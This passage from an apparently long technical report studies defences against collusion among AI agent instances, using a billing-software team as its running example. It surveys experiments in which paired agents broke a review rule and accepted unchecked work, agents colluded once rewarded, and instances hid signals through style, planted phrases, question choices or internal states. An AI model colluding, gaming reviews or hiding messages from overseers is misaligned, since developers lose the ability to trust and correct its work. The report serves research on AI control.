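The developer can restore the connection between messages without revealing who sent them. Software gives each instance a pseudonym, such as "Worker 7", and attaches it to everything the instance writes. The orchestrator can then learn that Worker 7's test reports are unreliable, recognise repeated warnings, and send follow-up questions without knowing which model Worker 7 runs on. The benefit would be smaller in a team with frequent handoffs, where a billing instance works for only a few hours and has little time to build up a record. Its successor could inherit the pseudonym, but a record earned with an overfull context would be a poor guide to an instance that starts with a fresh context.

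Stable pseudonyms also help would-be colluders, who need to find one another again to exchange favours. A reviewer might pass Worker 7's flawed code on Monday and expect Worker 7 to return the favour on Wednesday. In the experiments reported in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents favoured members of their own group. Some of this favouritism survived when the researchers hid the group labels, because the agents remembered which individuals belonged to which group. When the same individuals appeared under fresh random names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models. The experiments tested group bias rather than secret bargains, but colluders who expect repayment would need the same kind of memory.

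A misaligned instance could do honest work for two days and then rely on its good record to get one bad change past a busy reviewer.

Changing the pseudonyms every day would limit both problems, but honest instances would lose what they had learned about one another. Alternatively, software could keep the records and attach a rating to an unsigned message, such as "most of this sender's earlier reports were correct". The rating would have to be coarse, since "correct in 17 of 19 reports" could identify the sender as surely as a name. Somebody would also have to check enough reports to calculate it. Messages that carry proof of their claims would reduce the need for a record. None of these measures would stop an instance from recognising a partner by its style or planting an agreed phrase in the text.

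### Removing details

The best measurements of what happens when agents lose details from the text they read come from privacy research. That research aims to keep personal data from leaking, not to prevent collusion, but an agent that needs a redacted file path is stuck whatever the reason for the redaction.

How well a model can work with redacted text depends heavily on what replaces the missing details. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, gave four models 200 synthetic tasks modelled on work in a code repository. When a generic marker replaced each path and password, each model succeeded at 2.5% of the tasks. Placeholders that showed what type of item was missing raised this to between 20.5% and 38.5%. With the paper's own system, SlotGuard, the models succeeded at 89.5% to 100%, close to the 93.5% to 100% they achieved with the original text.

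SlotGuard keeps the parts of a path that an agent needs to use it. For example, it turns `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into something like `REPO_ROOT_1/legal/SENSITIVE_DOC_1.pdf`, which preserves the folder and file type. Software outside the model restores the real path just before a command runs, so the model can open a file without learning its full name. Not counting an optional search for sensitive names, the rewriting took a median of 14 millionths of a second per turn, far less than the extra model call that paraphrasing requires. But SlotGuard creates new identifiers for each session. If a billing instance left a note about `SENSITIVE_DOC_1`, its successor might not know which file that was unless the developer passed on the list of substitutions.

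Consistent substitutes can't replace information that the task depends on. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, tested several kinds of masking on GPT-4o mini, an older model. On a test of multi-step reasoning, it scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 when each name had its own consistent placeholder, and 0.52 when one generic marker replaced them all. On a test that required finding answers in retrieved documents, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 even with consistent placeholders. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no clear difference. In one economics question, the masking hid the euro's rise from $1.36 to $1.40, and the model concluded that the euro had fallen. Masking like this would make it very hard for a billing team to work on currency conversion.

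Removing only what the recipient doesn't need interferes much less with the work. *ToolMinimize* (2026) stripped unneeded private details from the commands that three models sent to software tools, and every task still succeeded. However, a tool's definition specifies which fields it requires, and a message between programmers comes with no such list. Experiments with agents that operate phones show that masking too much hurts performance. In *PriMobiBench* (2026), coarse masking of the screen cut one agent's action consistency, a measure of task performance, from 0.807 to 0.533. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) found that leaving essential details visible restored only part of the lost performance, largely because the software that detected private details made mistakes about what to hide.

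Masking occasionally improves the work. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical support assistant that copied details from past clients' cases into its answers. After placeholders replaced those details, it wrote general templates instead, and its answers improved. An instance writing billing code could also benefit if a real customer's tax number were masked, since it might otherwise copy the number into the program.

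Placeholders give limited protection because they hide names but leave the statements about them intact. In tests of agents handling private information, *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) found that an agent given "PERSON_1" instead of a name still disclosed what that person had done. A colluding writer could tell its partner that "the tests miss a flaw in `SENSITIVE_DOC_1`", and the partner would know to avoid checking that document. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the statement itself, which an honest reviewer would need to read.

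## Fixed message formats and length limits

Paraphrasing and redaction change a message after an instance has written it. A developer can also restrict what instances may write. The strictest format allows only a verdict, such as "accept" or "reject". Looser ones allow a score, such as a 90% probability that a module works, or a form with set fields for the files changed, the tests run and the results. A message budget limits a message's length but not its content. If the billing team's developer allowed only verdicts, a reviewer could reject the rounding code but could not tell its writer which line was wrong.

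All these restrictions leave less room for a hidden signal or a secret offer. A verdict carries at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and a form can be designed without a field for proposing a bargain. Idowu and colleagues claim that formats restricted to task-relevant information can leave legitimate work intact, but warn that agents could still signal through the timing or order of their actions.

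The claim is true almost by definition if the developer already knows which information is relevant. In practice, the developer has to guess before the work begins. The studies below give some idea of how much a wrong guess harms the work, but they used artificial puzzles and ordinary teamwork, and none was designed to test a message format as a defence against collusion.

### Scores in place of facts

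Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, worked out how much a team loses when its members exchange probabilities instead of what they have seen. In their simplest example, one agent knows which of two connector types, A or B, a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The two types are equally likely, and the order has no influence on the delivery. Each agent must report the probability that the connectors match. Whichever type an agent sees, the other connector is equally likely to be A or B, so the agent correctly reports 50%. Whoever receives the two reports therefore learns nothing, although the names of the two types would show whether the connectors match.

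Chu and Shen call the information that perfect probability reports leave out the reporting loss, and define it as

I(Y; U | S, P*).

Y is the outcome the team wants to predict, here whether the connectors match. U is everything the agents have seen privately, and S is what they all know. P* is the list of probabilities they would report if each reasoned perfectly from S and its own share of U. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The whole expression is how much the private evidence would still reveal about the outcome to someone who already had the shared information and every agent's report. It equals the uncertainty that remains with the reports minus the uncertainty that remains with the evidence itself:

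H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U).

In the connector example, "match" and "no match" are still equally likely, so the first term is one bit. The second term is zero, so the loss is one bit, which is the entire answer. A more capable model would not reduce this loss, because the definition already assumes perfect reports.

A harder version of the task added requirements for capacity and operating temperature. When software combined the agents' probability reports with a standard formula, the team judged 44 of 60 deliveries correctly. When a model received the agents' facts and made the decision, the team judged all 60 correctly. The results were the same for all three models tested, which were two sizes of Qwen3.5 and a small Gemma 4. A team that always answered "no" would be right about as often as the team that scored 44, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product are mismatches.

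The theory also predicted the size of the loss. In nine variants of another puzzle, the penalty that Chu and Shen measured for Qwen3.5 27B was within 0.020 nats of the calculated reporting loss (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The 9-billion-parameter model was much further from the prediction because it made mistakes in its own forecasts and in reading the full evidence. A developer could use the formula to estimate the loss from a score-only format before running a team, but only for a task whose probabilities somebody can write down, which excludes five days of programming.

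Scores lose nothing in some tasks. Chu and Shen had three agents each read a sensor that was right 70% of the time about whether a machine was faulty. All three could also see a shared inspection. The sensors' errors were independent, so once the machine's true state is known, one reading says nothing about another. In that case, the reports can be combined exactly. If O₁, O₂ and O₃ are the odds of a fault that the agents report, and O_S is the odds from the inspection alone, then

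joint odds = (O₁ × O₂ × O₃) / O_S².

The division is needed because each of the three reports already includes the inspection, which should count only once. Suppose an inspection that is 75% reliable indicates a fault, which gives odds of 3 to 1. If each agent's sensor agrees, it multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, so each agent reports 7 to 1. Multiplying the three reports gives 343, and dividing by 9 removes the two extra counts of the inspection. The joint odds are then about 38 to 1, a probability of 97%. Both Qwen models reached the exact answer this way for all 32 patterns of readings.

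Parts of the billing project resemble the sensors. If three instances run separate tests on the same module, the orchestrator may need only their estimates of whether it works. The earlier mix-up between cents and euros is more like the connectors, because the two instances could each report 95% confidence in their own code without revealing the mismatch. A verdict carries even less information than a probability, so it wouldn't reveal the mismatch either.

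### Asking before answering

A sender who is allowed to state facts still has to know which ones the recipient needs. Chu and Shen studied this with a lookup problem. One agent has a manual that lists K error codes and whether each requires a repair. The other knows which code a machine is displaying. If only the agent with the manual may send a message, the message needs on the order of K bits to work for any code. If the other agent can ask first, it needs about log₂ K bits to name the code, and the reply takes one more bit.

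For K = 64, a message that covers the whole manual takes 64 bits, one for each code. Asking about a single code takes six bits, because 2⁶ = 64, and the answer takes one more, for a total of seven.

Chu and Shen tested this with 100 manuals, half with 16 codes and half with 64, and a budget of 64 tokens. Each entry took the form "E017=1", so a complete manual needed 124 or 460 tokens and exceeded the budget. A program that sent as many entries as possible could fit seven, which included the right one in 29 of the 100 cases. The model that received them had to guess in the other 71 and got 74 answers right in total. When the agent with the code asked first, both Qwen models answered all 100 correctly. They also answered all 100 correctly without a separate question when the code was public from the start.

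This advantage depended on a wasteful way of writing the manual. Chu and Shen also had software pack four entries into each character, which reduced a 64-code manual and the query to about 30 tokens. Qwen3.5 27B then answered all 50 test cases without needing to ask first. For a developer worried about collusion, it matters that software packed the entries, because an instance that composed its own dense string could put almost anything in it, and a person reading the messages would have trouble noticing.

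Agents can also misread a message that contains everything they need. With 1,024 codes, the packed manual fitted within a limit of 256 tokens, but Qwen3.5 27B answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 when Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 tokens to 32,768. Letting agents ask questions first does not always help either. Gemma failed to pass on the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and it answered 35 cases correctly when it could ask first and 37 when it could not.

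Short exchanges can take a lot of computation. In the main lookup test, asking first cut the average length of the delivered messages from 61 tokens to 28. But it took three model calls instead of one, and Qwen3.5 27B used about 12,200 tokens per case in total, up from 4,700. A developer who counts only the tokens in messages would miss this extra computation.

The billing team's reviewers would therefore benefit from being able to ask questions, even if only from a fixed list. A reviewer could ask "Which unit does this function return?" and get a short answer. Without such questions, the writer would have to anticipate everything a reviewer might want to know. The list also gives colluding instances a narrow channel, since a choice among 64 permitted questions can carry six bits.

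### Forms with set fields

A form is a compromise between a bare score and free text. In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) compared several kinds of message in ordinary teamwork, using Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In one arrangement, four agents worked in sequence: one wrote a plan, the next criticised it, the third revised it and the last solved the problem. Passing on only each agent's conclusion worked relatively well there, because the fixed order of roles already determined what the recipient should do with it. In the other arrangement, two agents each held half of the passages needed to answer a question. Passing on only conclusions worked much less well, because each agent needed the evidence its partner had seen and had to know what was still missing.

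Huang and colleagues then designed a form with three fields: ACTION for what the sender did or what should happen next, STATE for the evidence behind it, and RESULT for the output itself, such as a fact or corrected code. When evidence was divided between two agents that used the largest model, agents using the form scored 61.5 out of 100 on one set of questions, compared with 50.1 for a free-text system that kept the full conversation. They also used 4,821 tokens per question instead of 8,857. The form also worked in two real coding systems. With it, agents in OpenHands solved more problems and used 10% fewer tokens per solved problem, while agents in SWE-agent solved about as many problems but read half as much text.

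These gains support Idowu and colleagues' claim that a format can leave legitimate work intact. However, each field still held ordinary language, including whatever evidence the sender chose to give, so a colluding writer could put a false excuse for a failed test in the STATE field as easily as in an unrestricted message. The form mainly removed rambling and repetition, and it would do little to stop collusion. A form that allowed only numbers and fixed options would be harder to abuse, but it might exclude the evidence that made Huang and colleagues' version useful.

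Other comparisons give mixed results. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) measured how much teams improved after prompt optimisation. The average gain was 1.6 points with free text, 2.4 points with a few loosely defined fields, and 4.3 points with a strict form that included confidence and supporting evidence. Teams with strict forms therefore benefited more from better prompts, but did not necessarily perform better overall. The gains were smaller and less consistent in programming, where running the code determines whether it is correct. *CypherMAS* (2026) tested how reliably agents route messages through a network. Switching from strict messages to free text raised the success rate of seven models and lowered that of four. For Qwen3.5 9B, success in a network with one central agent rose from 1% to 48%. In one type of network, free text also roughly doubled the number of model calls that Qwen3.6 27B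 made, because wordy requests led to further rounds of confirmation, while GLM-5.2 needed fewer than half as many. A developer would have to test a format on the model that will use it.

Filling in a form can lose information. In the rewriting tests described earlier, Zeng's small model kept only 80% of the facts when it first converted a brief into a form with six fixed fields, far fewer than when it wrote careful prose. Over the next five rewrites, however, the form lost only 5 more percentage points, about a third as much as the prose. Fixed fields seem to preserve the facts that survive the first conversion, which could be useful in a long chain of messages. The stronger model lost almost nothing in either format, so for capable instances, which fields the form has probably matters more than how hard they are to fill in.

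The billing team's form might have fields for the files changed, the tests run and the result, but none for the earlier warning about the search index. An instance could leave the warning out or put it under "result", where the orchestrator's software might reject it. The developer could add a field for known risks once somebody notices the gap, but the first warning may already have been lost. A field labelled "other" would accommodate such warnings but would also let free text back in. Routing only that field through a paraphraser or a human reader would limit the risk, and if instances used it rarely, the delay would be small.

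### How much room a message needs

A length limit hardly affects honest work until it excludes something the recipient needs. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test on 72 steps of a benchmark called ContextBench. Doubling the limit reduced the number of truncated messages from 64 to 20, but correct steps rose only from 59 to 60. Most of the missing text evidently made no difference to the decision. In other tasks, extra text supplied useful context or only gave the recipient more to process, so the limit's effect depended on the recipient's task.

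How the developer divides the token budget also matters. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, the agents shared 64 tokens and spoke in turn. The first speaker had 21 tokens and was advised to send at most two facts, although the three facts that mattered would have fit in 19. With Qwen3.5 27B, the agents omitted the order's temperature requirement from 40 of 60 exchanges and judged 53 of the 60 deliveries correctly. When each agent had 32 tokens and a recommended limit of four facts, they judged all 60 correctly.

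Senders may also send less than the limit allows. In the lookup test, Qwen3.5 27B chose to send 4.9 entries on average when seven would have fit, partly because its instructions recommended no more than five. A cautious recommendation can thus keep a team from sharing information that would have fit within the limit. A generous limit would not solve everything, since even groups that are allowed to talk freely often fail to pool what their members know. Omissions are harder to fix in short notes to a successor, because the writer has usually stopped work by the time anyone could ask what is missing.

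### When honest agents cannot comply

A length limit can do more damage when it conflicts with another rule. In September 2026, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita described an experiment by Xinrui Shi and Diyi Yang of Stanford University and Yanzhe Zhang of Georgia Tech. Pairs of agents completed ten rounds of tasks, such as testing Python code or querying a database. After each round, they exchanged messages and decided whether to accept each other's work. A rule allowed them to accept it only after checking their partner's complete log of the task. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but agents could send at most 200 characters per message and 1,000 per turn, so an honest agent had to reject everything.

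The agents also received points when their verdicts matched the true quality of the work. They did 85% to 94% of the tasks correctly, so following the rule usually meant losing these points. In 94% of the sequences, across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without the log in at least one round, and they did so in 66% of all rounds. Some pairs openly agreed to ignore the rule. In others, one agent broke the rule first and its partner followed, or both reached the same conclusion without discussing it.

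Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the incentive in *PROVE* with a short calculation. If the partner's work is correct with probability p and a correct verdict earns 10 points, accepting without evidence earns 10p on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). The model they used, Qwen3.6 27B, had an 87% success rate, so accepting, which broke the rule, earned 8.7 points on average, and rejecting, which followed it, earned 1.3. The pressure to break the rule grows as agents become more competent. Agents that followed it were told after most rounds that they had been wrong, and after a few rounds one wrote in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing."

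The result would have been poor even if every agent had obeyed. If a reviewer rejected all work, the orchestrator would not learn which parts were faulty, and the billing team would have to throw away or recheck code that was mostly correct. The cap thus forced an honest team to either produce a useless review or break the rule. Some developers might even approve of an agent that accepted a convincing summary in these circumstances, so "collusion" is a debatable name for part of what the experiment measured. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) calls accepting summaries a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule. He is more concerned that agents continued after he told them that the reward had stopped.

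The 94% figure alone doesn't show how much the length limit contributed, because there was no comparison with a looser limit. Agents might have skipped the logs even if they could have sent them. Luo and colleagues provide part of that comparison. Over six rounds of the same game, both agents accepted without the log in 40.0% of rounds with a limit of 100 characters per message, 43.3% with 200 and 51.7% with 400. All three limits were too short for a complete log, so even at 400 characters the agents had no honest way to accept.

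In ten-round games, letting agents send the full log reduced the share of verdicts that accepted work without it from 72.5% to 47.5%. The second figure is probably too high, because the automatic check required an almost exact copy and missed some complete logs that agents had pasted in a different format. A more tolerant check gave 35%. Agents still often accepted work without evidence they could have obtained, so the length limit was only part of the cause.

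The reward also contributed to the collusion. Cahyono ran a version of the game with three models and found that pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, even with the 200-character limit. He also lifted the limit for pairs that were already colluding and planted faults in one agent's work. With complete logs available, their partners accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for two of the models and 2 of 45 for the third. Under the limit, Luo and colleagues' untrained model had accepted about four out of five pieces of defective work. The two studies used different models and faults, so the gap between these figures is only a rough guide to how much the limit increased acceptance of faulty work.

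A developer can avoid the conflict by requiring evidence that fits within the length limit. In a smaller test with GPT-6 Luna, Cahyono replaced the rule about complete logs with one that asked agents to quote the last line of their test results. Agents that had been colluding sent this line in 55 of 60 cases, and none of the five verdicts given without it was an acceptance. A single line is weak evidence, though, because every test can pass when the tests are too easy, and a dishonest writer could invent the line.

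Luo and colleagues trained the agents instead. They rewarded verdicts for the evidence behind them, even if an unsupported guess would have been right, and joint acceptance without the log fell from 65.0% of rounds to 1.0%. The trained agents did their own tasks about as well as before. But while the limit was in place, they rejected nearly everything, although 87% of the work was correct, so training restored obedience but did not make their reviews useful again.

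The billing team would do better to deliver the evidence separately. Luo and colleagues suggest records that agents cannot alter, such as digitally signed test results or logs that allow additions but no changes. The test server could send its full log straight to the reviewer while the writer's own messages stayed limited to 200 characters. The writer would still choose the test names that appear in the log, so the developer might have to replace them with numbers.

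## Dividing information among instances

Siloing gives each instance only the files, instructions and data that its part of the job seems to require. To divert customers' payments unnoticed, an instance in the billing project would need to know how the software stores bank details, when new code goes live and which checks run first. If three instances each know a different one of these facts, none of them can plan the theft alone.

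Instances given different information could still try to pool what they know. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler argues that successful collusion tends to become harder as the actors' knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse. One reason is that it is hard to check whether a partner is keeping to a bargain. Idowu and colleagues point out that unexpected behaviour may only mean that the partner has seen different information. Honest instances have the same difficulty. If two of them disagree about a customer's balance, one may have made a mistake, or both may be right about the records they can see.

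The experiments below used puzzles and ordinary teamwork, and none tested siloing as a defence against collusion.

### Deciding who needs what

A developer who divides information among instances has to know in advance which facts will matter together. For example, one billing instance might know that the nightly import of payments starts at 11 p.m. and takes three hours, while another knows that the software sends payment reminders at midnight. Neither fact looks relevant to the other instance's task, but together they mean that some customers who have paid will receive reminders. A developer who saw the connection could give both facts to one instance, but would already have found the fault.

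In a large project, the orchestrator usually divides the information among subagents. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this in 110 scenarios. Each scenario had two to six subagent roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information, and the model had to give each role exactly what it needed. One piece was a distractor that no subagent needed, such as a tip on writing prompts. The model either listed the pieces for each role or wrote the subagents' actual instructions. It failed the scenario if it left out a single piece that a role needed or included one that a role didn't need.

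The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 did best, at 62.0%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 31.4%. When they listed the pieces of information, models handed out an average of 2.2 surplus pieces per scenario, each of which breached the separation between roles. Sun and colleagues give the example of an orchestrator that passes a reviewer's private tests to the coder, who can then write code that satisfies those tests without solving the problem. Models also left out background that several roles needed. Reviewers went without it in 17% to 45% of cases, depending on how the team was organised.

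The pass rates understate how well the model assigned information, because one misplaced piece fails an otherwise correct answer. Sun and colleagues also didn't run the subagents, so nobody knows how many of the errors would have harmed the finished work. But the test was easier than a real project in that the model was given every piece of information before dividing it. A billing orchestrator has to assign files on the first day, before the import turns out to take three hours.

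### When the shared facts mislead

Psychologists study this kind of problem with hidden profile tasks. The facts that everyone in a group shares favour a wrong choice, and the right one becomes clear only when members pool the facts that each holds alone. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose a place of safety. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels stocked with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though there is also a driveway. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent also has one private fact:

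| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the level of the bridge. |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water. |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel. |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck. |

The first two facts together mean the bridge will flood, and the last two suggest nobody can get through the tunnel. That leaves North Hill. Each fact seems minor by itself, so the agent that holds it has little reason to bring it up.

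HiddenBench, the researchers' benchmark, contains 65 such tasks. They ran it on 15 models, most of them from 2025, without telling the agents that their information differed. After an open discussion, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% in groups and 98.1% with full information. People also did badly on three of the tasks, scoring 38.5% after discussion and 60.4% when they had every fact from the start. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), members of human groups in 65 studies spent much more time on what they all knew than on what only one of them knew.

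Anthropic ran a similar experiment with newer models. In 400 episodes per model, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. A majority chose the right option in about 85% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The other models' groups did worse than a coin toss, which would have been right in half the episodes. Tied votes may explain part of the shortfall, since only a majority counted, but the shared evidence also favored the wrong option.

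These tasks are close to a worst case. The researchers designed the shared facts to mislead, and 57 of HiddenBench's 65 tasks were generated automatically and kept only if GPT-4.1 agents nearly always got them wrong before talking to each other. A siloed billing team might work for days without facing a choice like this. The scores indicate how much a team can lose when a silo separates facts the team needs to combine, but they are little help in estimating how often that would happen.

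### Facts that stay private and facts that go unused

A siloed team can fail because an instance never passes on a fact, or because the others receive the fact and make no use of it. Suppose a decision depends on n private facts, each holder passes its fact on with probability s, and a team that has all the facts uses them correctly with probability u. If the holders act independently, and the team always fails when a fact is missing, its chance of success is

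sⁿ × u.

With four facts, s = 0.9 and u = 0.95, the chance is 62%, although every step is at least 90% reliable.

Li, Naito and Shirado separated the two losses on 18 of their tasks by making every agent disclose all its information in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Almost all of the loss had therefore come from facts that agents were free to share but never mentioned.

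When a developer silos the files but leaves messages unrestricted, the agents recover only part of what the silo removed. Encouraging them to share information helps somewhat. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 23% by default, 37% when researchers told them that their information differed, and 47% when told to share everything they knew. Accuracy fell to 13% when the discussion went from 15 rounds to 20, possibly because the agents were reinforcing a wrong consensus. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) points to a related problem. An agent can privately favour one answer while publishing another, which deprives the group of a reason to keep looking.

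Unused facts account for more of the loss in *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *SILO-BENCH* divided the data for 30 programming puzzles equally among the agents in teams of 2 to 100. The agents could communicate freely, and each was expected to give the complete answer. In the easiest puzzles, such as finding the largest number in a list, one agent can collect a single result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting the whole list, any agent may need data from any other. Over 1,620 runs with three open-weight models, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had a success rate of 36.9%.

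Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to one agent and calculated the share of its success rate that the team lost:

relative coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate).

The table shows the results for GPT-OSS 120B.

| Team size | Easiest: one agent | Easiest: team | Cost | Hardest: one agent | Hardest: team | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15.2% | 80.0% | 41.0% | 48.8% |
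| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 9.0% | 85.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 45.9% | 26.7% | 0% | 100% |

The single agent's score also falls because bigger teams came with more data. The team's score falls faster, especially on the hardest puzzles.

The researchers classified the failures in about 300 runs, and some runs had more than one kind. In 37.2% of the runs, an agent answered before it had gathered enough information. One agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28 of the others. In 29.9%, the agents ended up with conflicting answers. In 28.6%, the data had arrived, according to the logs, but the answer was still wrong, in one case by a single unit. Forced disclosure would not have fixed those errors. Once agents have shared the four evacuation facts, the right choice is fairly obvious, but sorting a list from 50 sources takes a lot of careful work after the data arrives. Much of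 the billing project is probably more like the sorting.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracked requirements through a programming team, using operating-system permissions to keep three roles apart. A planner could read the full requirements but could not touch the code, an executor wrote the code from a short brief and the planner's messages, and a verifier decided whether to approve the result. The planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms from the requirements, but only 24% of those terms appeared in the executor's commands and their output. The executor may have followed some requirements without repeating their wording, so the loss is probably smaller than the gap suggests.

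The weight a fact gets can also depend on who knows it. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the facts the same and changed which agents held them. Labels showing who held each fact swayed the model that made the final decision, and it gave more weight to facts that several agents knew. Siloing leaves many facts with only one instance, so an honest warning may get less weight because the developer has restricted who could confirm it. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which an AI facilitator got human groups to share more information, but their decisions did not improve.

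### Why some teams lose more than others

In Anthropic's experiment, dividing the facts lowered Mythos 5's score by about 15 percentage points and the other models' scores by between 64 and 83. Anthropic concludes that performance on these tasks rises with intelligence. In HiddenBench, however, neither a model's size nor its accuracy with full information reliably predicted how well its groups did. Versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Anthropic compared only its own models, while HiddenBench covered four families with different training, which may explain the difference.

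In the conversations, weaker models quickly agreed on East Town, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro agents remarked when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew, which may explain why their groups did better. Tests of a single agent don't measure this habit, so a developer would have to test the model in a siloed team to find out how much the silo hurts performance.

A model that is good at piecing together scattered facts also gets around a silo more easily. If Mythos 5 instances can pool what they know about a property purchase, they can presumably pool what they know about the payment system. Siloing may therefore give the least protection against the models that are best able to do honest work despite it.

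With GPT-4.1, discussion also helped less in larger groups, raising accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The larger groups had different tasks, so size may not explain the whole drop, but the result suggests that discussion may do little for a billing team of a dozen.

The harm to legitimate coordination also depends on how the developer divides the information. TeamBench's separation of roles did little harm overall. On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the team scored 0.5 points higher than one agent with full access, a difference that could easily be chance. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed the benchmark's results for six models and found that teams passed 36.0% of tasks and fully informed single agents 31.1%, but this difference was not significant either. A likely reason is that the planner had all the requirements and the executor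 had all the code, so related facts mostly stayed with one agent.

Results varied around this average. The team beat the single agent by 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent had done worst, and trailed by 7 to 10 points on the three-fifths where the single agent had done best. Some of this variation is probably chance, because when the single agent did badly on a task through bad luck, any team that tried the same task would tend to do better.

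Kim and colleagues also compared enforced roles with roles that existed only in the agents' instructions. Over 400 runs, they found no significant difference in pass rates, while enforcement cut the verifier's attempts to edit the code from 256 to 72. A small drop in pass rates could have gone undetected in a study of that size. Still, siloing the billing project by separating requirements, coding and review looks much less disruptive than splitting the requirements among a dozen instances.

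Withholding files from instances avoids some of the problems with asking them to keep secrets. *PAC-BENCH* (2026) tested agents that had to work together under privacy constraints and found that their performance dropped substantially. Some revealed protected information early on, some described it too vaguely to be useful, and some made things up. An instance that has never seen the bank details cannot leak them and doesn't have to work out how much it may say.

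### Attempts to close the gap

A simple discussion routine recovered most of the lost accuracy in HiddenBench. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts that mattered to the decision and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

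The routine suits tasks like the evacuation, where each agent has one private fact and will almost certainly mention it within two rounds. A billing instance that has read 50 files has thousands of facts the other instances lack, and would have to guess which two to share. Adding a critic is less dependable. Instructing one agent to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% on three tasks, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

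*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller to manage the discussion among agents. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. Based on these reports, the controller decides whether to challenge the leading answer, ask for an explanation of a disagreement, or request new evidence. It calls on the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's, or on the one that has spoken least and so may have information it hasn't shared. Across 12 models, this method was more accurate than fixed and unstructured discussions, and it sometimes beat a baseline in which every agent had all the evidence.

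The method takes a lot of computation, however. Before accepting a move, the system tries every alternative, generating a message for each and asking all the agents for their beliefs again. With four agents and four possible moves, that is at least 20 model calls for each message added to the discussion. The method also has a statistical guarantee, but it covers only a score based on things like disagreement and repetition, so a group can score well and still be wrong.

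Both methods work by revealing private facts, so they partly undo the silo. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tried to improve joint decisions while keeping the facts private. Two agents each saw half the squares of a small maze and took turns sending a message about the next move. Depending on the version, the message named a move or gave a probability for each of the four directions. These probabilities can show how strongly the sender favours a move but, as with the connectors earlier, may still omit what the recipient needs.

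Stating probabilities worked no better than naming moves for three of the four models. An agent may be overconfident or lean towards whatever its partner last said. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a small program on 100 solved mazes to correct each report in light of the previous one. The aim was calibration, meaning that a move given a 70% probability is right about 70% of the time. On 30 new mazes, the corrected reports at least doubled all four models' success rates after four rounds.

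The agents still did far worse than a model trained on such mazes. Some of the improvement came from the exit always being at the bottom right, which made down or right the correct move 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left worked about as well as the trained correction, though the correction did slightly better for GPT-5. A billing team would also need past decisions with known right answers to train on, which a new project doesn't have.

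GPT-5.4 nano agents solved almost no mazes even when they passed on their full responses, although the same model solved more than 85% when it could see the whole maze. Removing a message limit may therefore do little to help a siloed team whose members cannot understand long, messy explanations.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) let agents send a short visible message along with their internal state, the numbers a model computes as it reads. On a version of HiddenBench, this worked better than text alone. But people cannot easily inspect those numbers, and the visible message can look harmless even after someone has altered the numbers. A developer worried about collusion who allowed this would be giving the instances a private channel that carries far more information than any channel a paraphraser could filter.

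## Isolating instances that work on the same project

Isolated instances each work on their own copy of the project. They cannot message each other, and they cannot see each other's changes until software combines the copies. Siloing, by contrast, limits what each instance knows but may still let instances talk. If the billing team were isolated, a misaligned coder could not ask another instance for a favour or agree on a false account to give the reviewer, but an honest coder also could not warn the others that it was about to rename a function.

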